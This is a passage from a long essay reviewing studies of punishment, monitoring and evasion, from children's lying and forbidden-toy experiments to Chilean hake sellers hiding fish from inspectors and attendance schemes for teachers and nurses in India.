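Later work has mostly looked for ways to make confession easier. Brock University's *Brock research provides tips to reduce children's lying* describes an experiment by Angela Evans and Talwar with 228 children aged three to eight. After most of the children had peeked, the experimenter read them a story about a broken window. Children were most likely to confess if the character confessed and the mother praised the honesty. Hearing only about the confession, or only that the mother would be pleased by the truth, worked less well. Evans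 advises parents to keep some penalty but reduce it for a child who confesses, for example to one week without screens instead of two.

### Harsh parenting over several years

Two studies from the National University of Singapore followed children long enough to test whether strict parenting comes before dishonesty. In one, published in *Child Development* in 2026, Liwen Yu and colleagues studied 479 families. When the children were four and a half, their mothers answered questions about how authoritarian each parent was, meaning how much the parent combined high control, little warmth and harsh discipline without explanation. The children also did a drawing task on an Etch-a-Sketch, which the researchers used to judge how self-critical they were. At six, the children played a dart game in which they could cheat.

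NUS (2026) reported that 61% of the children cheated. Children with more authoritarian fathers were more likely to cheat, and had tended to be more self-critical at four and a half. Yu suggested that such children feel they have to look flawless, and cheat to avoid feeling inadequate. The paper reports no such link for mothers.

The dart game result differs from the West African one, where lying was more common at the harsher school but peeking was common at both. In the dart game, children with stricter fathers broke the rule more often. If strictness was the cause, it failed to produce compliance even before anyone questioned the children.

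The other study, published in *Developmental Psychology* in 2025, followed 302 families with children between seven and nine and measured lying as well as cheating. The researchers distinguished harsh punishment, such as slapping and spanking, from ordinary discipline and from ignoring the child. Only harsh punishment predicted more deception over time. Children whose parents punished them harshly at seven were more deceptive at eight. Beliefs such as having to do well to be liked accounted for part of the link.

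The link also ran the other way. Children who were more deceptive at eight had parents who punished more harshly at nine, which NUS called a troubling cycle. A survey taken at any single age would therefore find that harshly punished children lie more even if the punishment had no effect on them, because their parents would be reacting to the lies. Following the same families over time reduces this problem, since punishment at seven can't be a response to lies told at eight, though it could be a response to lies told at six. Impulsiveness might also lead a child to get into more trouble, be punished more and tell more lies.

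It is also unclear how much these links matter in practice. NUS describes them as significant, but in statistics that means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and a significant link can still be small. Ryan Hong, one of the researchers, said that strict parenting "doesn't directly cause dishonesty" and instead changes how children see themselves, which then leads to cheating and lying. That would still be an indirect causal effect, and studies that only observe families can't establish either step with confidence.

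In *Cross-sectional and longitudinal influence of parenting practices on children's antisocial lie-telling*, Carl and Bussey (2025) studied lies that children aged 3 to 15 actually told to hide a violation. Children whose parents endorsed harsh punishment were more likely to lie at the time, but not a year later, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting effect of punishment. Warm parenting was linked to less lying a year later, but not at the time. Parenting was related to lying in only one of the two situations the researchers set up.

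I would put more weight on the short-term effect of fear than on the idea that harsh punishment gives children a lasting habit of lying. Carl and Bussey's result fits the short-term explanation, as does the 2015 experiment, where a single sentence about getting into trouble cancelled the effect of an appeal to conscience. The study of 302 families is the best evidence for a lasting effect, but its finding about parents' reactions shows that something other than harsh punishment could easily be the cause.

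### Obeying without adopting the rule

Punishment could also fail without any lying. A child may obey only because of the threat and never come to think of the rule as worth following. Psychologists call adopting a rule as one's own internalisation, and a child who hasn't internalised the rule has no reason to keep it once the threat is gone.

Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith compared mild and severe threats in a 1963 experiment with 22 nursery-school children. Each child ranked five toys. The experimenter put the child's second favourite on a table, forbade the child to play with it and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild version he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe version he said he would be very angry and would take all his toys away and never come back. Each child went through both versions, several weeks apart.

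No child touched the forbidden toy under either threat, so both threats worked by the usual measure of compliance. The children then ranked the toys again. After the mild threat, eight of the 22 liked the forbidden toy less than before and four liked it more. After the severe threat, none liked it less and 14 liked it more.

Aronson and Carlsmith explained this with cognitive dissonance, the theory that people find it uncomfortable to act against their own wishes without a good reason, and relieve the discomfort by changing what they think. A child who gives up a favourite toy because an adult might be annoyed has only a weak reason, and can supply a better one by deciding that the toy isn't so nice. A child facing a severe threat already has a strong reason, so can go on wanting the toy.

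On this account, the severe threat only removes children's need to persuade themselves that they don't want the toy. It doesn't make them dislike the rule. A further comparison supports this, because 7 of 11 children liked the toy more after the experimenter took it out of the room without any threat. Children may therefore come to want a toy more whenever they can't have it.

A child who likes a toy less may still play with it. In 1965 Jonathan Freedman told boys aged about seven to ten not to play with an expensive battery-powered robot, again using a mild or a severe threat, and almost all of them obeyed. Several weeks later a different experimenter left each boy with the same toys and didn't forbid the robot. Roughly a third of the boys who had heard the mild threat played with it, compared with two-thirds or more of those who had heard the severe one. Freedman had stayed in the room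 with some other boys during the first session, and for them the severity of the threat made little difference later. This suggests that the mild threat reduced later play only if the boy had resisted the robot while alone.

The second experimenter had not forbidden the robot, so the boys who played with it were neither disobeying nor hiding anything. Mark Lepper's 1973 experiment came closer to measuring dishonesty. He forbade seven- and eight-year-olds to play with a toy, threatening some mildly and others severely. About three weeks later, he gave them a game in which they could win a prize only by reporting a false score. The children who had obeyed the mild threat cheated less than those who had obeyed the severe one.

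Other psychologists reproduced the change in liking several times over the next decade, but most of their studies were small by today's standards. The theory behind them, dissonance theory, has since done badly in a much larger test with adults. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported an experiment across 39 laboratories, in which nearly 5,000 students wrote essays against their own opinions. The theory predicted that students who felt free to refuse would change their minds more than those who felt they had to write, but they did not. That experiment involved no children, toys or threats, so it doesn't refute Freedman. It still makes the explanation less secure than the textbooks suggest. Freedman's result came from a few dozen boys, and it needs to be repeated in a large study before anyone relies on it.

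If the explanation is right, it may also account for the odd result in the 2015 peeking experiment. The internal appeal was to tell the truth because it was right, and a threat gives children something else to think about. The external appeal was already about the adult's reaction, so a threat distracted children from it less. The simpler explanation, that children are less willing to confess when it could get them in trouble, doesn't account for why a threat weakened the external appeal so much less.

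Adults who work under surveillance may lose some of their sense of responsibility in a similar way. In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Chase Thiel and colleagues first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those who were monitored admitted to more rule-breaking, such as taking unapproved breaks, working slowly on purpose and stealing equipment. This survey has the same weakness as one of punished children, because employers may monitor the workplaces where people already break rules. So the researchers also gave about 200 employees tasks on which they could cheat, and the half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more.

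A theory based only on the chance of getting caught predicts the opposite. The monitored employees were also more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour, and the researchers think this explains the cheating. People may stop regulating their own conduct when they feel that someone else is doing it for them. The effect was weaker among employees who thought the organisation treated them fairly, so how people understand the monitoring seems to matter as well as how much it can detect.

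## Fish sellers in Chile who learned the inspectors' routine

Most of the experiments with children lasted a few minutes, too short to show what people learn from repeated monitoring. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) followed Chilean fish sellers through a month of inspections and recorded how their evasion changed from week to week.

Low- and middle-income Chileans eat more Pacific hake than any other fish. The government bans catching and selling it every September, when it breeds. The fishing boats are small, work at night and land their catch at hundreds of scattered villages, so Chile's fisheries service, Sernapesca, chose to enforce the ban at the street markets where most people buy hake. A seller caught with hake during the ban loses the fish and pays a fine of US$200, about two weeks' earnings. Sellers already knew about the ban in 2015, but until then inspections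 had been irregular.

### The trial

The sellers rotate between markets in fixed groups called circuits, and usually set up in the same place twice a week. The trial covered 106 circuits in central Chile, outside Santiago. Of these, 41 were randomly assigned to receive inspections, 14 a consumer information campaign, 42 both and 9 neither.

The researchers also assigned the inspection schedules at random. Inspectors were to visit some circuits once a week and others twice, either on fixed days or on days that changed from week to week. The inspectors knew where and when to go, but not that they were part of a trial.

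For the campaign, Sernapesca mailed letters to about 20,000 addresses, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban.

### What the inspectors missed

Sellers were supposed to stop selling hake, but the fine depended on what an inspector found at the stall. To see what sellers were doing, the researchers sent out 29 mystery shoppers, who posed as ordinary customers and tried to buy hake even when none was on display. Most were women in their forties, like the typical customer. They made about 900 visits to stalls that September without knowing which markets were under inspection, and nobody fined a seller over what they reported. Their reports were therefore an independent check, like the phone calls to the insurance company's customers.

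Inspectors found illegal hake in 11% of their 659 stall inspections. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak say this is about a third of the shoppers' rate, but shoppers found hake at 26% of stalls over the whole month, which makes it closer to two-fifths. The two groups did not visit the same stalls on the same days, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the inspectors missed.

The shoppers also found out how sellers were avoiding fines. Some kept the hake in a cooler, often behind the price board, and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and said it was frozen fish from August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine a seller who made this claim.

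The claim that the fish had been frozen since August was mostly untrue. Many sellers told the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer it. Sales of "frozen" fish also became more common as the month went on, even though real August fish would have been harder to keep by then.

Another weakness of the inspectors' log was that it covered only the markets they visited, so it did not record sellers who took their hake to other markets.

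One September, more than 900 checks turned up hake only three times. Soledad Tapia, Sernapesca's director for the Valparaíso region, took this as a sign that people were respecting the ban, according to the Chilean news site La Región Hoy. She may be right, but the figures would have been much the same if sellers had learned to hide their hake.

### Sales fell, and the remaining sellers hid more

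Hake became scarcer in every group of markets during September, including those with neither inspections nor a campaign. The table shows how many percentage points further the chance of finding it at a stall fell in the other groups. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| | Fresh hake on display | Any hake, including hidden and "frozen" |
|---|---|---|
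| Inspections only | −17.8 (−33.9 to −1.7) | −13.0 (−30.4 to +4.4) |
| Campaign only | −13.3 (−26.2 to −0.4) | −13.1 (−27.6 to +1.4) |
| Both | −17.9 (−32.4 to −3.4) | −13.9 (−32.3 to +4.5) |

Inspections appear to have caused a fall of almost 18 points when only the fish on display are counted, but 13 points when all hake are counted. Concealment therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the apparent improvement. The rest seems to be real, though the interval for all hake includes zero.

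Other evidence suggests that inspections reduced sales. Shoppers in inspected markets reported buying hake about 0.11 fewer times a month than shoppers elsewhere, who averaged 0.49 purchases. Fishermen who supplied inspected circuits were 24 percentage points more likely to say they had earned less than in the previous September. Some sellers stopped setting up their stalls, and accounting for this slightly raises the estimated fall in sales of all hake, to 14 percentage points.

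This result calls for caution because, before the first inspections, the mystery shoppers were already about 9 points more likely to find hake in the inspection-only markets than in the comparison markets. The gap could easily be chance, and the analysis adjusts for it. But it means the inspected markets ended up only about 4 points below the comparison markets, and markets that happen to start high often fall further even without inspections.

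The evidence that inspections caused concealment is stronger. After inspections began, 7.2% of sellers in inspected circuits offered "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold it hidden. The mystery shoppers found neither practice in markets that had only the information campaign, or in uninspected markets more than ten kilometres from an inspected one. When they returned six months later, with hake legal again, they found no stalls hiding it.

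Both tactics were rare in the first week. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or "freezing" it, and after a fourth inspection practically all of them were. Some sellers must have taken up concealment during the month, because concealed sales also grew as a share of all stalls, which wouldn't have happened if the only change had been open sellers giving up.

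### What a seller learns from an inspection

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which an inspection has two opposite effects. It makes the seller expect more inspections, which discourages selling. But the seller also learns how inspectors work, for example that they rarely look in the coolers at the back, and so gets better at hiding the fish. The chance of catching a concealed violation therefore falls as the seller gains experience, whereas it was fixed in Hochberg's model of the clerks.

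Let *v* be the profit from a day of selling hake, *F* the fine, and *c* the cost of hiding the fish, mostly from lost customers. The seller thinks an inspector will come that day with probability *p*, and that hiding the fish will prevent a fine with probability *g* if the inspector comes. On average, selling openly pays *v* − *pF*, selling hidden fish pays *v* − *c* − *p*(1 − *g*)*F*, and not selling pays nothing.

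Suppose that a day's profit is $20, the fine is $200 and hiding costs $2. These numbers are invented, but they show how one seller's best choice could change as inspections continue:

| | At the start | After a few inspections | After more inspections | If inspections become very frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of inspection (*p*) | 5% | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| Chance that hiding prevents a fine (*g*) | 10% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
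| Average gain from selling openly | $10 | −$10 | −$20 | −$50 |
| Average gain from selling hidden fish | $9 | −$6 | $6 | −$3 |
| Best choice | Sell openly | Don't sell | Sell hidden fish | Don't sell |

The first few inspections stop this seller, who doesn't yet know how to get around them. After a few more, the seller has learned enough to make selling worthwhile again, even while expecting inspectors more often. An evaluation that ended at the stage shown in the second column would have found complete compliance.

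The seller in the model estimates *p* from experience. In some of the paper's simulations, the seller begins as if inspectors had come on 2 of the last 40 days, an estimate of 5%. If they then come on 5 of the next 10, the estimate rises to 7 in 50, or 14%. The model assumes that sellers learn to hide equally fast whether or not they are selling hake at the time. This simplifies the calculation but is probably not quite right.

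### Why fixed days and frequent visits did worse

The next table compares the inspection schedules. It covers all hake, and the changes are again in percentage points relative to the comparison markets.

| Inspection schedule | Change in chance of finding hake | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable days | −6.0 | −22.3 to +10.3 |
| Unpredictable days | −19.2 | −37.6 to −0.8 |
| Twice a week | −7.0 | −25.6 to +11.6 |
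| Once a week | −16.2 | −33.8 to +1.4 |

Predictable inspections are easy to avoid because sellers rotate between markets. If inspectors always come to the Tuesday market, a seller can leave the hake at home on Tuesday and display it on Friday. In the second half of September, sellers tended to sell more hake on weekdays when inspectors had not been coming. Sernapesca chose which market in a circuit to visit, partly for convenience, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison in the table.

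Even in the model, predictable inspections sometimes work better. A seller in the example who has learned to hide well stops selling only when the chance of inspection exceeds 30%. Suppose inspectors have enough staff to create a 40% chance of inspection at one market, or 20% at each of two. If they split their time, experienced sellers keep selling in both markets, but if they concentrate on one, sales there stop. With twice the staff, they could stop sales in both by dividing their visits evenly.

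More frequent visits speed up both kinds of learning. In the paper's main simulation, frequent inspections reduced sales faster than infrequent ones at first, were less effective between about the 12th and 24th periods, and then became more effective again. By then sellers had little more to learn about hiding, while the higher risk of inspection continued to deter them. So the model may justify inspecting less often during a month-long ban, but not when a rule applies all year.

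Other economists had suggested both ideas before the trial. In an earlier version of *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) cite a 1989 paper by Mookherjee and Png, which showed that random audits work better than fixed ones when audits are costly and people can hide what they do. They also cite Deniz Okat, who argued in 2016 that fewer audits can deter more fraud because each audit gives people a chance to learn the auditor's methods.

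### How strong the evidence is

The trial is less precise than you would expect from 900 shopper visits. The researchers assigned whole circuits to each treatment, and sellers in the same circuit see the same inspectors and probably talk to each other. The precision therefore depends mostly on the number of circuits, which was 106, and only 23 of those had no inspections planned.

The result for predictability is more convincing. If the schedule made no difference, a gap at least this large between predictable and unpredictable inspections would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The gap stayed at 12 to 14 points when the researchers accounted for spillovers between markets and for stalls that had closed, and when they changed how they defined which markets received the campaign. However, circuits on unpredictable schedules received slightly more visits, an average of 2.7 against 2.4,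 which could explain a little of the gap.

The evidence on frequency is much weaker. A gap as large as the one between weekly and twice-weekly inspections would appear by chance 28% of the time, and allowing for closed stalls narrows it from about 9 points to 6. The effects of the two schedules started out similar and diverged later in the month, as the learning model suggests. But the model allows frequent inspections to do either better or worse in the short run, so a gap in either direction would have fit it.

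Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak write that the strategy of frequent visits "backfired". J-PAL's *Information and enforcement to reduce overfishing*, a case study from the research network that helped run the trial, goes further, stating that predictable and more frequent visits did not reduce sales of illegal hake. The data can't establish that, because the confidence interval for the effect of twice-weekly visits includes a fall of more than 25 points.

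The inspections also didn't go entirely to plan. According to their reports, the inspectors never visited about 31% of the circuits they were supposed to inspect, and they made at least one visit to 22% of the circuits they were supposed to leave alone. This probably makes inspections look less effective than they were. The researchers also had not specified their tests of the learning model in advance, and they learned about the "frozen" fish only after the shoppers had started work.

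The link between the number of visits and concealment is also hard to interpret, because a fourth inspection usually comes late in the month. Sellers may have learned from the inspectors or heard what others were doing. About 4% of sellers in uninspected markets within ten kilometres of an inspected one hid or "froze" hake, so word had probably spread.

The shoppers may also have missed some concealment. A seller who kept hidden hake only for regular customers could have turned the shoppers away, which would make inspections look more effective than they were. But the shoppers recorded only whether a stall had hake, not how much it sold, and a seller who moved the fish from the counter to a cooler may well have sold less.

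The trial covered one product for one month, which was too short to show whether sellers would get better at hiding over several years. An Indian programme that penalised absent nurses took about 18 months to lose its effect. Sellers also had a legal alternative, so complying was easier for them than it would be for someone with nothing else to sell. Many switched to pomfret, a larger and more expensive fish.

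### Telling the customers instead

The information campaign reduced the chance of finding hake by about as much as inspections did, and it didn't lead to any concealment the shoppers could detect. A seller has little reason to hide fish from a customer who doesn't want it. Using both measures worked no better than using one, although the researchers had hoped that informed customers would refuse to buy hidden hake in inspected markets.

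Consumers in the campaign markets reported buying hake 0.28 fewer times during the month than consumers elsewhere, who averaged 0.49 purchases. J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* wrongly presents this as a fall in the percentage of consumers who bought hake. People who had just been asked by letter not to buy hake may also have been reluctant to admit buying it.

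The campaign cost about $16,000 and the inspections about $63,000. Assuming a typical stall has 25 hake for sale, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimate that the campaign cost $4.98 for each fish it saved and the inspections $6.05. Unpredictable inspections cost $4.51 per fish, even though they needed more staff on call, while predictable ones cost $13.11. Weekly inspections cost $4.13 per fish and twice-weekly ones $17.79. The estimated effects behind these figures are so uncertain that the differences between the four cheapest options mean very little.

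Sernapesca repeated and expanded the campaign from 2016, and later ran similar ones for other species. It was still asking consumers to avoid hake in September 2024, according to La Región Hoy's *Sernapesca lanzó veda de la merluza común* (2024). It had also carried out more than 4,500 inspections that year, but only about 700 were at places where people buy or eat fish. Most of the 16 tonnes of seafood it seized came from vehicles.

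Sernapesca also made its market inspections less predictable and directed more of them at the markets with the worst compliance. Jorge Toro Da Ponte, Sernapesca's former deputy director, says in J-PAL's case study that the service used location data from the trial to identify those markets. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, where the researchers write that they never told the government which sellers or markets the shoppers had caught, and that nobody used the shoppers' data to target inspections. Toro Da Ponte may have meant the inspectors' own records. If shoppers' reports did start to bring inspectors to a market, sellers would have reason to distrust unfamiliar customers, and the shoppers would no longer be an independent check.

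The size of the hake population doesn't show whether any of this worked, because it also depends on how much boats catch during the rest of the year. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Merluza común* (2025) reports that scientists advising the government classified hake as overexploited for a 13th consecutive year and recommended cutting the 2026 catch limit by 15%. They have also proposed gradually extending the ban by a week at each end. A longer ban would give sellers more time to learn how to avoid inspections, but in the model it would also give frequent inspections more time to become the better choice.

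## Nurses and teachers whose attendance was checked

The Chilean sellers avoided fines by learning where inspectors looked, but an employee whose supervisor will excuse absences doesn't need to learn how to avoid checks. In Udaipur, a rural district in Rajasthan, India, the local charity Seva Mandir helped run two programmes that tied pay to recorded attendance. Teachers in the charity's own village schools came to work much more often, and the improvement lasted for years. Government nurses also improved at first, but within about 18 months they were absent as often as unmonitored nurses, even though their recorded absences had not gone up.

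### Teachers with cameras

Seva Mandir ran about 150 small schools for children who might not otherwise go to school. Each had a single teacher, so the school closed whenever the teacher stayed away. Seva Mandir scolded teachers who were often absent and threatened to dismiss them, but about 40% of its teachers were still absent on a typical day.

In *Incentives Work* (2011), Duflo, Hanna and Ryan studied 113 of these schools. In 57 randomly chosen schools, the teacher received a camera with a sealed date and time function. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

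Teachers in the 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month, about $23. A teacher with a camera earned 500 rupees for any month with ten valid days or fewer, and 50 rupees for each day beyond the tenth:

pay = 500 + 50 × (days attended − 10)

A teacher who attended 15 days therefore earned 500 + 50 × 5 = 750 rupees, and one who attended 25 days earned 500 + 50 × 15 = 1,250. In a comparison school both would have earned 1,000. For teachers who attended at least ten days, total pay equalled 50 rupees for every day worked.

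Researchers also visited every school about once a month without warning. The teachers knew that these visits did not affect their pay, so the visits were an independent check. Over 30 months, the researchers found 21% of teachers absent in the camera schools and 42% in the comparison schools. Nearly a quarter of comparison teachers were absent on more than half of the visits, while every teacher with a camera was present on at least half.

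Under this rule, a teacher could cheat by turning up for both photographs and going home in between. Duflo and colleagues had a visit and a photographic record for the same day in 1,337 cases, and the two agreed in 80% of them. In another 13%, the school was open but the photographs did not earn the teacher a valid day, often because they were less than five hours apart. In 7%, the school was closed despite a full day's photographs. Teachers had left between the two pictures in only about 4% of cases.

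The pay formula offers a way to tell whether the teachers responded to the money or to the daily record itself. A teacher who has been ill and has only five valid days near the end of the month can no longer get past ten, so coming in earns nothing extra until the next month. Teachers in roughly this position were 19 percentage points more likely to work on the first day of the new month than on the last day of the old one. Those who had already passed ten days showed no such jump. The cameras were in use on both days, so pay is the most likely explanation.

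Duflo and colleagues also built a model of how teachers decide each day whether to work. With the bonus set to zero, their preferred version predicted 12.9 days of work a month, the same as the actual figure in the comparison schools. This suggests that recording attendance without paying the bonus would have had very little effect on how often teachers worked.

Seva Mandir measured attendance, but its goal was for the children to learn. Teachers with cameras came in more often and did not seem to teach less when they were there. When visitors found a school open, these teachers were as likely as the others to be addressing the pupils or to have used the blackboard. Pupils attended about the same share of open days in both groups, so those in the camera schools received about 30% more days of teaching.

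The teachers' pay did not depend on test results, so the pupils' scores are a second independent check. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher, roughly enough to move a child from the middle of the comparison group to the 57th percentile. By February 2006, 26% of them had also moved on to a government school, which required them to demonstrate basic competence, compared with 16% in the comparison schools.

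Seva Mandir kept the programme going. In the year to September 2007, teachers were present on 72% of visits to the camera schools and 61% of visits to the others. The gap had lasted four years, though it had narrowed from 21 percentage points to 11.

### Nurses with time stamps

Seva Mandir next took the idea to the government health service. The smallest public clinics, called subcentres, provide first aid, malaria treatment and care before and after birth, and most have only one nurse. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) cites a survey that found that subcentres were closed 56% of the time they should have been open. The nurse was on duty somewhere else in the area in only 12% of those cases.

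From early 2006, nurses at randomly chosen subcentres had to sign a register fixed to the wall three times a day and stamp it with a locked, password-protected machine that printed the date and time. At 33 subcentres with a single nurse, Seva Mandir monitored attendance on Mondays, when the district had told all nurses to stay at their posts. At another 16, it monitored a second nurse on three days a week. The researchers compared these subcentres with 51 others.

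The district's chief medical officer announced that a nurse absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for every recorded absence, and that a second such month would bring suspension. In a month with four monitored Mondays, a nurse at a single-nurse subcentre could miss two without losing pay, but a third absence would cost three days' pay.

Field officers made unannounced visits to check who was there. The table gives the share of Monday visits to single-nurse subcentres on which they found the nurse present. The July figures are approximate readings from a graph.

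| Period | Monitored subcentres | Comparison subcentres |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| July 2007 | 25% | 35% |

The early improvement is less certain than it looks in the table, because nobody visited the comparison subcentres until September 2006. Banerjee and colleagues call the first gap statistically significant, but their standard error implies a 95% interval from about −1 to +57 points. Their estimate for all days of the week is more certain, at 24 points with an interval from 6 to 43. Nurses also came in more often on unmonitored days, so they weren't simply moving their absences to those days.

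The second nurses' attendance also improved at first. In May 2006, visitors found them present on over 60% of monitored days, about 15 percentage points more than in comparison subcentres. By July 2007, their attendance had fallen to about 30%, about the same as in the comparison subcentres.

### How absences disappeared from the record

In the stamped registers from February 2006, the second nurses were present all day on about half of the monitored days and absent without an excuse on almost 20%. They had an approved excuse on 17% and a machine problem on 3%. Their actual attendance fell over the following year without a matching rise in recorded absences, because more days were recorded as excused or as machine problems. Some nurses lost pay early in the programme, but very few did later.

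Nurses could cause the machine problems themselves. A nurse whose machine had failed didn't have to stamp the register until Seva Mandir repaired or replaced the machine, and its staff could do that only if they found the nurse at the subcentre. A nurse could therefore go unmonitored for longer by staying away. Some machines came back looking as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and nurses had told Seva Mandir they would do this. In September 2007 Seva Mandir began requiring nurses to bring broken machines to a nearby office and collect them within three days.

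The nurses' excuses depended on their superiors' cooperation. A day spent on official business, such as a meeting, a survey or a vaccination session, was an "exempt day" and counted as attendance. The primary health centre, the larger clinic that supervised the nurses and paid their salaries, was responsible for checking these claims. Banerjee and colleagues asked officials there for the centre's own lists of exempt days, but the officials refused to share them. Exempt days increased because nurses reported more work away from the subcentre, which nobody could verify, while the number of meetings did not increase. Some of the reported work consisted of activities that the head of the district health administration had already ruled out as excuses.

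The supervisors were either handing out excuses or accepting invented ones. Banerjee and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, because in both cases the health administration had undermined its own rule. This is often called capture, which means that the people responsible for enforcing a rule protect those who break it.

Capture differs from the concealment in the Chilean markets because better detection would not have solved it. Seva Mandir sent the chief medical officer graphs of the rise in exempt days, so the evidence was available to anyone who wanted to act on it. A penalty restores honest work only if cheating is likely enough to trigger it, and an absent nurse with an exemption was very unlikely to be penalized.

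Banerjee and colleagues think the health officials never wanted the programme. The idea came from the head of the district, but the officials, who could hardly refuse, had to deal with angry nurses. Cancelling a rule that required nurses to come to work half the time would have been embarrassing. By approving excuses, the officials complied on paper and left the head of the district with no grounds for disciplining anyone.

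Patients put little pressure on the nurses either. Even in the good months, visitors found fewer than one patient on average at an open subcentre. Most people in the area had long ago turned to private practitioners or traditional healers, and many mistrusted the nurses because they suspected them of caring only about sterilising people. A nurse who spent the day in an empty clinic could reasonably have doubted that the attendance rule served a purpose.

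### Why the teachers' programme lasted

The two programmes differed in several ways, so comparing them can't establish which difference mattered most. Researchers stress the difference in who could grant exceptions. Seva Mandir employed the teachers, checked the photographs and paid the salaries, and it applied its rules strictly. Some teachers complained that they got no credit for a day of four hours and 55 minutes. Seva Mandir did credit them for days lost to a faulty camera, but they had to report the fault within 48 hours, and it then sent someone to replace the camera.

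J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that attendance incentive schemes quickly collapse if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply them. A Kenyan trial, summarised in J-PAL's *Showing Up is the First Step* (2009), supports this. Principals were to give a bicycle to each preschool teacher who attended regularly, and the school could keep the money if a teacher fell short. Every principal reported that the teacher had qualified, but unannounced visits found absence just as high as in schools without the prize.

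A later trial in Uganda had a different result. Cilliers, Kasirye and colleagues (2018), in *Pay for locally monitored performance?*, asked head teachers at 45 primary schools to report their staff's attendance by phone every day. In 25 of these schools, teachers received a bonus of about 12% of a typical monthly salary for each month in which the head reported them present on four randomly chosen days. Heads could easily have reported absent teachers as present.

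Attaching a bonus to these reports raised real attendance by 8 percentage points, according to the researchers' own spot checks, while reports without a bonus had no effect. Heads in the bonus schools falsely reported absent teachers as present no more often than heads in the schools without a bonus, and they left fewer absences unreported. These results contradict Campbell's law, which predicts that attaching money to the reports would corrupt them.

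Cilliers and colleagues suggest that a head teacher who wants teachers in class can use the bonus to bargain, by agreeing to report a teacher present only if the teacher comes. If so, discretion is dangerous mainly when the supervisor gains little from good attendance. That fits the Udaipur officials, who had to deal with the nurses' complaints and got no visible benefit when the nurses came to work. The Kenyan principals are harder to explain, because they were much more lenient than the Ugandan heads but presumably also wanted their classes taught.

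The employer's wishes may therefore matter more than the rules themselves. Seva Mandir had designed the camera programme to solve a problem it cared about, and it could enforce the rules without much resistance. Its teachers were local people on short contracts with little political influence, and many others wanted their jobs. Most of the nurses, by contrast, had permanent government posts. The second nurses were on yearly contracts, which may be why their improvement lasted somewhat longer, but it too had vanished by July 2007.

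Teachers and nurses were also paid differently. With good attendance, a teacher could earn more in a month than the old salary, and each day past the tenth added 50 rupees. One teacher said the higher pay had made running the school more interesting. Nurses could only lose money, and those who already came half the time had nothing to gain by coming more, so the nurses had good reason to press for the scheme's removal. However, a reward alone doesn't protect a scheme from lenient supervisors, since the Kenyan principals were lenient even though they were handing out a reward.

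Teachers and nurses also faced different situations once they arrived. Teachers found a class waiting and usually taught it, which took little preparation or extra effort, while nurses found hardly any patients. Even a perfectly enforced attendance rule might have done little for health in Udaipur, because the clinics had lost their patients' trust.

### Thumbprints in Karnataka

In 2010 the government of Karnataka, a richer state in southern India, decided to monitor staff at its primary health centres with thumbprint readers. Unlike the nurses' programme, this was the state's own idea, and the state planned to extend the system to every centre if it worked. Dhaliwal and Hanna (*The devil is in the details*, 2017) tested the system by assigning readers at random to 140 of 322 centres. Staff scanned a thumb when they arrived and left, and a mobile phone sent the records to the state capital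 each day.

The planned penalty was a deduction from the employee's leave. Staff can exchange unused leave for money, so many doctors officially took hardly any and stayed away without using leave. The government almost never deducted anything. Each deduction required a written notice, a reply from the employee and decisions by several offices. Doctors could approve up to five days a month of outside work for themselves. Sub-district health officers handled further exemptions and approved nearly all of them, despite repeated instructions that they should be rare.

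The readers nevertheless had some effect. The table compares attendance at random visits after the readers arrived. The changes are in percentage points, and the intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| | Present at comparison centres | Change with thumbprint readers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 31% | +1.4 | −3.8 to +6.6 |
| Nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists | 40% | +7.3 | +3.4 to +11.1 |

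This counts against the view, which the camera study seemed to support, that monitoring achieves nothing without a penalty. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that nurses minded being seen as delinquent. The health officers expected nurses to attend 23 or 24 days a month but doctors only 16, so a doctor's absence was less embarrassing. Officials were also afraid of losing doctors, who could earn more in private practice. Some staff may have expected the government to carry out its threat.

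Nearly all of the improvement came between 9 and 10 in the morning. Nurses said they had started catching earlier buses. Doctors were also 13 percentage points more likely to be present in that hour, but their attendance showed no sign of increasing during the rest of the day. This would fit doctors coming in to scan a thumb and then leaving, but the estimates for later hours are too imprecise to establish it.

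The thumbprint records would have been a poor basis for penalties anyway. When visitors found an employee at work, the machine had no thumbprint from that person that day in 43% of cases, so automatic leave deductions would have punished many people who had come to work. When visitors found someone absent, the machine had recorded at least five and a half hours of attendance in about 7% of cases.

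Patients may have benefited from the longer hours. Among women who had recently given birth, 18% of those near comparison centres reported a baby weighing 2,500 grams or less. The share was 4.6 percentage points lower near centres with readers, though the 95% interval just includes zero. Women near centres with readers also paid more for their deliveries and knew less about the cash and other help the state owed them. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff made up for the inconvenience of monitoring by charging patients extra or keeping benefits meant for them. If so, the readers reduced absence but encouraged misconduct that nobody was recording.

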